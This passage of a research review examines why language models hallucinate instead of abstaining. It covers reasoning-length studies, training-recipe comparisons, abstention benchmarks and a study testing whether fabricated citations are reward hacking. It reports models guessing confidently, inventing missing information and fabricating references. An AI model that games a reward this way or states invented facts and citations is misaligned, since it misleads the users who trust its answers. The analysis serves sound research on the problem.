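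Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and report that the wrong answer first appears 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains at low effort but only 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker support than it looks, because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appears after more words in them than in the low-effort chains. The models do spend a larger part of the chain on a wrong answer once they have proposed it, and they repeat it more often.

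At low effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes abstained because it used up its reasoning budget before it finished, rather than out of caution. With a larger budget it would answer more of these questions and get some wrong, so its errors would increase even if its threshold for answering stayed the same.

Two further experiments suggest that extra computation is not harmful in itself. When GPT-5 mini could search on a set of difficult research questions, more reasoning cut its error share from 16.6% to 8.0% and raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the error share by more than 10 percentage points. In the other experiment, five models answered each question up to 15 times in separate chains, which cannot reuse one another's mistakes, and a majority vote decided the final answer. Errors fell for all five,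 mostly because the models abstained more often.

None of this explains why longer reasoning makes some models more willing to answer. Each model's weights were the same at every reasoning budget, so the effects of past rewards were too. A model could have learned to end a long chain with an answer because training rewarded correct answers, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this and leave the cause to later work.

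### Do false facts in the chain cause false answers?

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning chains themselves. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using mostly one-fact questions, 1,000 from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. With up to 100 attempts per question, all three models found the right answer to more questions when reasoning was on.

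Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA, the benefit shrank once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens, so a longer chain can help less even when it contains no false steps.

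The content of the reasoning helped as well. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly after listing the kings in order. To test this more generally, the researchers extracted the facts from each chain and removed any that gave away the answer. With reasoning off, the model did better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. Since recalled facts influence the answer, false ones plausibly do harm.

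To look for that harm, the researchers used a model that could search the web to check the facts in 100 chains per question. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of chains with only true facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate in chains with false facts against its rate in chains without them. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, and the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Chains with false facts therefore seem to succeed less often even on the same question, but random noise could also pull the slope below 1, since some of the rates came from as few as ten chains.

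Even a reliable difference between attempts at the same question would not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues point out that the researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them. The model may have settled on a wrong candidate answer early and then produced false facts to fit it. Or it may have recalled the subject poorly on that attempt, which would cause both the false facts and the wrong answer. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise identical chain would separate these possibilities.

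Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if the model used only chains whose facts were all true. Compared with using all chains that contain any facts, accuracy would rise from 30.2% to 31.3% on the SimpleQA questions and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So even if the whole association were causal, avoiding false facts this way would prevent only a small part of the errors on these tests. The method cannot help on questions where the model never writes a chain free of false facts.

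### Which errors accumulation can explain

The clearest candidates for such errors are questions that a model gets right when it answers directly but wrong after reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off in which accuracy rose overall with thinking on, but some correct answers became incorrect. A few answers would change this way by chance if the model simply answered twice, so a fair count should subtract them. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, only one in twenty new errors was of this kind before subtracting chance changes.

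Accumulated errors can also explain wrong answers to questions that a model could not answer directly. If an answer depends on three facts and the model recalls each correctly 90% of the time, it will get all three right only about 73% of the time. These errors add to hallucination on multi-step questions, but they don't show that reasoning made things worse, because the model would have failed more often without the chain of reasoning.

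When a question asks for a single fact that can't be derived, such as somebody's birthday, a wrong answer after a long chain of reasoning is usually a failed guess rather than the result of an earlier false step. If the model never learned the birthday, a false step can't be what made it answer wrongly. Zhao and colleagues prove that further reasoning cannot add information about such a fact beyond what the weights already hold. Calderon and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that leading models had stored but failed to recall directly, and only 5–15% of those they had not stored.

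## What do comparisons between models show?

The ideal test of the grading-incentive account would compare two models that differ only in how their developers rewarded them. Published comparisons rarely approach this ideal, and Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that such comparisons do not isolate a cause. But these comparisons can still show whether hallucination rises where the account predicts, and how much answering habits vary among models with similar knowledge.

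### Twelve pairs and three training recipes

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compares 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. Each pair answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, without the Wikipedia excerpts that normally accompany TriviaQA. Another language model graded the answers.

The pairs cover three training recipes. Four of the reasoning models learned from demonstrations of long reasoning and then from reinforcement learning, three from reinforcement learning alone, and five only from distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. The table gives the smallest and largest changes in accuracy for each recipe, in percentage points.

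| Recipe | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Distillation alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with the full training recipe improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All three models trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA, with MiMo-7B-RL-Zero falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. Of the five distilled models, four got worse on SimpleQA and three got worse on TriviaQA.

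A simple incentive account does not easily explain these results. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to checkable problems whether or not demonstrations come first, yet accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Most of the distilled models also became less accurate, even though distillation involves no such reward.

The grading-incentive account can best explain distilled models by saying that a student model copies its teacher's habits. If DeepSeek-R1 learned from its reward to answer nearly everything, and the reasoning it wrote for its students nearly always ends in an answer, the students could learn to answer nearly everything without ever receiving a reward themselves. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because demonstrations that always end in an answer would have the same effect if a person had written them. To isolate the effect of the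 teacher's reward, someone would have to distil the same student from two teachers trained with different rewards.

A more basic problem is that Yao and colleagues measured accuracy but not abstention. Guessing more cannot lower accuracy, so MiMo's 30-point drop must have another cause, such as more slips, poorer recall or unfinished answers. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer false answers, since o3 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than o1 on PersonQA. So the study shows that some training recipes damage factual accuracy, but not which recipes make a model more willing to guess.

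Some of the errors were failures to finish an answer. Yao and colleagues had a language model check wrong outputs for what they call flaw repetition, in which the reasoning returns to the same faulty idea in different words. It appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA and 5.6% of GLM-Z1-32B's. DeepMath-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, while GLM-Z1-32B had the full training recipe. In one example, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating a line of dialogue from a television series and never gave an answer. Yao and colleagues count this as a hallucination, though a user would see it as a malfunction.

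The study also weakens one version of the knowledge-gap explanation, in which heavy training overwrites stored facts. Relative to their base models, GLM-Z1-32B's parameters had changed nearly 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's. Yet GLM-Z1-32B improved on both tests, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

Calibration improved or worsened along with accuracy in the models Yao and colleagues checked. They measured a model's confidence by asking each question ten times and taking the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for the distilled Qwen3-14B. They also claim that the weaker recipes destroy information about uncertainty inside the model. However, nine of the ten probe accuracies they report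 are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mix-up, so the claim needs to be tested again.

The counterpart also differs between recipes. All three models trained by reinforcement learning alone were compared with base models, but only one of the four with the full recipe, GLM-Z1-32B, was. Two others were compared with chat models, and Qwen3-32B was compared with itself with thinking switched off, which tests the effect of thinking rather than training. Results also vary with the test. Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, while Li and Ng found R1 less truthful on all three of their tests.

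### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention directly. It draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some concern the future, and others leave out necessary information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

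Questions like this largely rule out missing knowledge as an explanation, because pretraining could not supply the dog's weight. A model that gives a dose either failed to detect that the weight was missing or detected it and answered anyway.

The researchers define abstention broadly, as admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or correcting a false premise. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is how often the tested model abstained on questions that called for it.

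The best-known result is that reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, shown in the first four rows of the table. The other rows cover Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
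| The same, distilled from R1 | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| The same, fine-tuned to reason (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reinforcement learning | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after | 79% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before reinforcement learning | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after | 75% | 51% |

The two models' abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% is an average in points. Relative to their starting rates, the drops were 30% and 39%. Both models also became more accurate, so the training had not simply gone wrong.

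Ravikumar (2026), who argues for new benchmarks in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also notes that the figure covers two pairs of models. He attributes the drop to rewards that depend only on the final answer, which he argues train models not to decline questions. But developers trained both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another model, with no reward for correct answers. The incentive account can explain these drops only if the two models learned not to decline from the models whose reasoning they were trained on.

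The Tülu models test the effect of the reward more directly. Preference tuning raised abstention by 10 points in both the larger and the smaller model. In the next and last stage of training, developers rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with checkable instructions, and abstention fell by one point in the larger model and two in the smaller one. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this effect as a degradation, but it is much smaller than the drops after distillation. Longer reinforcement learning might reduce abstention more, but OpenAI's o1, which had large-scale reinforcement learning, still abstained on 66% of these questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

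The test procedure may exaggerate the drops in the distilled models. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer" before the response. Those words may make a model less likely to respond with a question or abstain. The ordinary chat models did not get this prompt.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning chains than in their final responses. Models sometimes noted that information was missing, then invented it and answered. If these doubts reflect real uncertainty, the model could have used them to abstain but answered anyway, as the incentive account would predict. The doubts may instead be a stylistic habit, since the method behind s1.1 encourages the model to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Counting doubts in the chain as abstentions caught more of the unanswerable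 questions but also flagged more answerable ones.

More capable models were not reliably better at abstaining. The 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions where they should have. Extra knowledge should reduce wrong guesses about birthdays, but it seems to do little to help a model recognise that a question has no answer.

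### The same model before and after a binary reward

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained the models themselves, so they could compare each one before and after training. They trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using a binary correctness reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

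All the problems in this version of the training had answers, so abstaining was never rewarded. The researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with an estimate of what the model usually receives, whereas GRPO compares it with the average reward for a group of answers. PPO should affect abstention in much the same way, because an abstention scores below the estimate whenever the model has some chance of solving the problem.

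All four models declined to answer unanswerable questions less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less of the same problems after training. Abstention also fell on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located, even though the training contained only mathematics.

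This is much better evidence for the training version of the incentive account than the pairs of released models are. The starting model is the same, the reward is known, and abstention fell on questions unlike those in training. The result also agrees with the *TruthRL* and *KARL* experiments, in which a binary reward nearly eliminated abstention. But the reward may not be the only cause of the drop, because training on thousands of problems that all have answers could teach a model to expect an answer, whatever the reward. The scoring was also strict. It counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as abstention, so a model that wrote "not enough information" there would have been marked as answering.

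Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions made unanswerable by removing or altering key information. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table compares models trained without and with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on SelfAware | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
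| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Abstention became common in the three larger models, but the smallest barely changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few points, though on a set of 40 harder competition problems it fell by 7 to 10 points in three models. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B dropped from about 55% to 45% when half the problems were unanswerable.

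The reward in this experiment was still binary, and only the questions had changed, so that "I don't know" was sometimes the right response. A binary reward therefore discourages abstention only when all the training questions have answers. BBQ, the bias test, also avoids this problem because "can't tell" is often the correct answer.

The results of Shi and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Training rewarded a model for noticing defective questions, which is a different skill from noticing that it never learned a fact, and gave it no reward for admitting that a solvable problem was beyond its ability. More seriously, all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but without answerable ones for comparison, we can't tell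 whether it had learned to identify unanswerable questions or had started to decline factual questions in general.

A fault in the training data could have encouraged models to decline problems they could have solved. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems altered to have no answer and found that about 87% had been altered correctly. A model could have been rewarded for declining some of the rest.

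As further evidence that a habit learned on mathematics can spread, Ravikumar cites Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that were not available to them. He argues that the training taught the models always to produce an output. But he also reports that the same problem appeared when the researchers prompted a model to reason without any new training. The reward used in the mathematics training can't explain this second finding, so reasoning itself may contribute.

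### Released models with similar knowledge

The small models in these experiments differ greatly from the commercial ones that people use. For commercial models, the most informative comparison is AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues that supplied the non-correct error rate. A language model generated its questions from authoritative sources, and they cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the net score runs from −100 to 100.

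At the launch in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Anthropic's models did well mainly by abstaining more, and those from OpenAI and xAI mainly by answering more questions correctly. Larger models tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more cautious.

The differences in caution were especially clear in spring 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, but of the questions it did not answer correctly, it got 86% wrong rather than declining to answer. The equivalent rates for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were 50% and 36%. Jackson and colleagues give net scores of 20, 33 and 26 for the three models, and the other figures in the table are calculated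 from these numbers. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Non-correct error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

Gemini is a better match for GPT-5.5 than Claude Opus 4.7 is, because Gemini's accuracy was within two points of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 attempted 94% of the questions and Gemini 78%, and the additional attempts correspond to about 2 points more right answers and 15 points more wrong ones. People often contrast GPT-5.5 with Claude, which was wrong only about half as often. That comparison is harder to interpret because Claude also got 11 points fewer right, and we can't tell how many of those answers it knew but declined to give.

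A shortage of facts cannot explain that difference. Gemini probably stored at least as many facts as GPT-5.5, since it got nearly as many questions right while attempting fewer. It also seems to have tended to decline questions it would have gotten wrong, since declining at random would have left it with far fewer right answers.

Two successive Google models show a similar contrast. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 54% of the questions right in an early test and had a non-correct error rate of 88%. These figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly. The later model had almost the same accuracy but answered only 22% incorrectly.

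OpenAI's net score rose by 14 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but Artificial Analysis attributes most of this gain to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in the hallucination rate. So a company can make its model more reliable on this test by increasing its knowledge or its caution, and companies have recently differed in which they relied on more.

### The latest scores

A low non-correct error rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer most questions. In September 2026, the lowest rate Jackson and colleagues reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model has only about a billion parameters and can store relatively few facts, so a rate this low means it declined nearly every question.

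In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results are not comparable with those from the spring. The next table shows the top three models on each measure in early November, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude models appear more than once because Artificial Analysis tests them at several levels of reasoning effort.

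| Place | Net score | Share correct | Lowest non-correct error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (extra-high effort), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is the only model in the top three for both net score and error rate. Its figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, gets 68% right and about 22% wrong, which gives an error rate of about 69% among the questions it doesn't get right. Compared with Gemini, Fable gives 9 percentage points more right answers but more than four times as many wrong ones.

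The ranking of the two models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher with no penalty, and Carbon scores higher with the benchmark's one-point penalty. They would tie at a penalty of about half a point.

There is little sign that developers trained their models on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.991.

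These scores are good evidence that models with similar knowledge vary widely in their willingness to answer. In the earlier formula, A_u differs a great deal even where k is probably about the same. The scores also show that a reasoning model doesn't have to have a high error rate, since Gemini 4 Carbon has strong recall and gives few false answers.

However, the scores don't show why the models differ. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to reason by reinforcement learning but did not disclose its training data or methods. OpenAI may have given abstention no credit in that training, or Google may have given it more credit than OpenAI did. The gap could also come from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, from preference tuning, or from one model having a better internal signal of what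 it knows.

The benchmark also offers a rough test of whether leaderboards shape models' behavior. By April 2026, AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, so developers had some reason to reduce wrong answers. The improvement in Google's models is consistent with that pressure. But GPT-5.5 took first place in the whole index even though 86% of its responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than abstentions. This suggests that good results on the other nine tests could easily outweigh the penalty for wrong answers on this one. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, still did better. In September, it had a net score of 44 and got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Customers' complaints about false answers could have led to the same change without any pressure from a leaderboard.

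## What happens when the instructions change and the model stays the same?

Two released models can differ in what they know, how their developers trained them and how willing they are to guess. If researchers put the same questions to one model under different instructions, its weights and the facts stored in them stay fixed. In the earlier formula for the error share, the instructions can change A_k and A_u, the proportions of known and unknown questions that the model attempts, but should have little effect on how many answers the model knows. The control is imperfect because an instruction can also make a reasoning model think for longer, which sometimes helps it recall a fact.

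Changing only the instructions can greatly increase a model's error rate. In the SimpleQA rerun by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 20.8% wrong. When prompted to make its best guess, it declined 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. Accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

Without any such instruction, o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, almost exactly the same share as GPT-5 mini got wrong with it. The change of instructions more than tripled GPT-5 mini's error share, so a difference in willingness to answer can by itself produce a gap as large as the one between the two models.

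### Stating the penalty

The main experiment in the *Nature* article also included instructions calling for more caution. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four reasoning models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

In the ordinary version, the models saw only the question. Wei and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, want a model to skip questions when it is not confident of the answer, but a model that sees only the question doesn't know how confident it should be. In the open-rubric version, the prompt also included a line stating the credit for abstaining, which was 0, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, and each percentage is also the confidence threshold t above which answering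 has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The researchers collected the answers to the bare questions once and rescored them at each penalty, according to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the notes published with their code. The notes list GPT-5.2 where the article names GPT-5, so it is not certain which version they tested.

They scored each version with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. When the prompt stated that abstaining earned nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

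| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

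Kalai and colleagues designed the experiment to find out which scoring would encourage developers to adopt the check. Under ordinary accuracy, in the first column, the check lowers every model's score. With the rubric in the prompt, it raises every model's score at all four penalties. At a penalty of 0, though, the score rises partly because the procedure changed so that the model no longer abstains when its answers disagree.

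The scores without the check are more informative about the causes of hallucination. At a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the prompt raised the scores of all four models. The models must have declined mainly questions they would have got wrong, because declining at random would have removed right and wrong answers in proportion and pulled a score like Grok 4's 0.02 even closer to zero. The models therefore have some self-knowledge and can act on it when the prompt gives them a reason to.

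We can also estimate how many errors the added line prevented. At a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Grok 4 got about 47% wrong when it saw only the question (0.49 − 0.02). With the penalty stated, it probably got no more than 49% right, its accuracy when told to guess, so its score of 0.22 means it got at most about 27% wrong. The added line therefore cut its wrong answers by at least two fifths, and the same calculation gives at least a quarter for GPT-5.

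Claude Opus 4.5 was already more cautious. It declined about a third of the questions when given no added instructions, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. If it then answered nearly every question, its wrong answers rose from about 30% to about 54% of all questions.

The four models ran with their default settings, so the differences between them are not a controlled comparison.

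### Why the models still answered too often

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, while never answering would have scored zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

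Poor calibration could explain this. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true figure is 60%, and the threshold lies between the two, it will answer and lose points on average even if it follows the rubric perfectly. Or the models may have learned a habit of answering that instructions only partly override, so they answer even when internal signals suggest they are probably wrong. Both explanations fit the finding that abstention rose with the threshold but not by enough.

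The consistency check helps separate the two readings, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. With the check applied to the bare questions, Gemini got 61% right and about 9% wrong. At a penalty of 3, that would score about 0.34 (0.61 − 3 × 0.09), even though the prompt did not mention a penalty. With the penalty stated but no check, Gemini scored below zero. Pairs of its answers therefore contained information about its errors that it did not use when it answered once. That fits the habit reading better than a complete lack of self-knowledge.

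The evidence is weaker for the other models. The same calculation gives about 0 for GPT-5, −0.09 for Grok 4 and −0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5. When Claude judged its two answers consistent, the answer it gave was still wrong about 37% of the time. A model that repeats the same false answer can't detect the error by comparing its answers, so poor self-knowledge may be a larger part of the problem for Claude and Grok 4.

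Even Gemini's result doesn't prove that a single response could have avoided the errors. The check requires a second answer to compare with the first, and a model that answers once doesn't have one. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can contain similar information before it begins to answer, but those experiments did not systematically test reasoning models.

Instructions seem to remove caution much more easily than they create it. A single instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5 mini's abstentions, while even a stated penalty of 9 points left the four larger models answering too often. A model can answer everything without knowing which questions it is likely to get wrong, but it needs that knowledge to abstain on the right ones. We would therefore expect this asymmetry even if no reward had ever favoured guessing, so it doesn't by itself show a habit of guessing.

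### A study of invented citations

Researchers can also look for guessing outside short factual questions. In the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent references because training favours answers that look well supported. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to represent. Here the measure might be whether an answer appears to have sources, which is much easier to judge than whether the sources exist.

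The study has 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research, split into three equal groups, or cells. The well-known cell covers often-cited works, which a competent model should be able to name. The obscure cell covers real works with only 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. The unanswerable cell covers works that don't exist, so any citation a model gives for them must be false. To make sure the invented works didn't exist, Naboulsi searched several databases and rejected any whose title was close to a real one.

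The important comparison is between the obscure and unanswerable cells, because a model probably can't recall the right citation in either. If that were the only cause of invented citations, the model should behave similarly in both. If training had taught it to invent them, Naboulsi expected the increase to be steepest in the obscure cell, where a real citation exists and the incentive to invent a plausible one is strongest.

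This argument assumes that the two cells are equally hard in every way that matters, which is doubtful. As with the invented works in Fan and colleagues' experiment, self-knowledge could produce a difference between the cells even if reward had no effect.

Naboulsi first tested 12 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training, from three families of open models: two sizes of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference tuning and a final release. Naboulsi later tested three more checkpoints, including the base and final versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

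Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, and one asked for a long answer but did not mention sources. The fourth said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across the first 12 checkpoints, 68% of responses to the neutral prompt contained a citation, compared with 32% of responses to the fourth. So these models, too, adjusted how much they claimed when the instructions changed, though fewer citations do not necessarily mean a smaller share of false ones.

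### What asking for sources did

In the study, a response counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fabricated citation. In the obscure cell, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. On 15 checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

The low fabrication rate in base models isn't a sign of honesty, because a response without citations counts as free of fabrication. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76% for its final release. Naboulsi also attributes the low rate partly to base models failing to follow the instruction.

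The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the checkpoint the same. The table shows the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation, averaged over the three cells.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first roster of 12 | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, first roster of 12 | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
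| Base, full roster of 15 | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, full roster of 15 | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The effect of asking for citations differed between post-trained and base models by 47.8 points on the first 12 checkpoints and 41.5 points on all 15. The three original base models fabricated less when asked for sources, but the fabrication rate of Qwen2.5-72B's base model rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi could not explain why. The increase in post-trained models is therefore the more dependable finding.

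Length is not the main reason the request for citations led to more fabrication, although longer answers have room for more citations. The prompt that asked for length alone produced fabrication in about 45% of post-trained models' responses, 28 percentage points less than the request for citations.

The number of citations matters more. A response counts as fabricated if any of its citations is false, so each added citation is another chance for it to count. Across the 15 checkpoints, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, this ratio fell to 2.28. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret because the request itself makes models cite more, but much of the effect clearly comes from the additional citations.

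The predicted concentration in the obscure cell did not appear. With 12 checkpoints, the odds of fabrication rose about 9% more per training stage there than in the well-known cell, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had predicted. With 15 checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the odds rose an estimated 7% less per stage in the obscure cell than in the well-known one. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the chance of detection was only 69%, so the result is moderate evidence against the prediction.

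How much this weakens the incentive explanation depends on what the reward measures. If an evaluator never checks whether a source exists, an invented one earns as much credit for a famous work as for an obscure one, so we should expect fabrication to increase everywhere, as it did. If the reward is for correct citations, a guess about a non-existent work can never succeed. Fabrication did rise more slowly in the unanswerable cell, but that may only be because it started higher there and had less room to grow, which Naboulsi mentions but did not test.

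Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, such as their number and how well they followed a standard format, to test whether a careless evaluator would favour the worse models. It rated responses from the final release of OLMo 2 above those from the base model 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance. So this evaluator rewarded quantity rather than convincing detail. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that any developer used such a reward.

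Another experiment tested whether a model's activations differ between real and fabricated citations. A probe trained on the activations of the smaller Tülu 3 model separated its real citations from its fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.886 on new questions. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The first probe used activations at the citation itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model could have detected the problem before it started writing.

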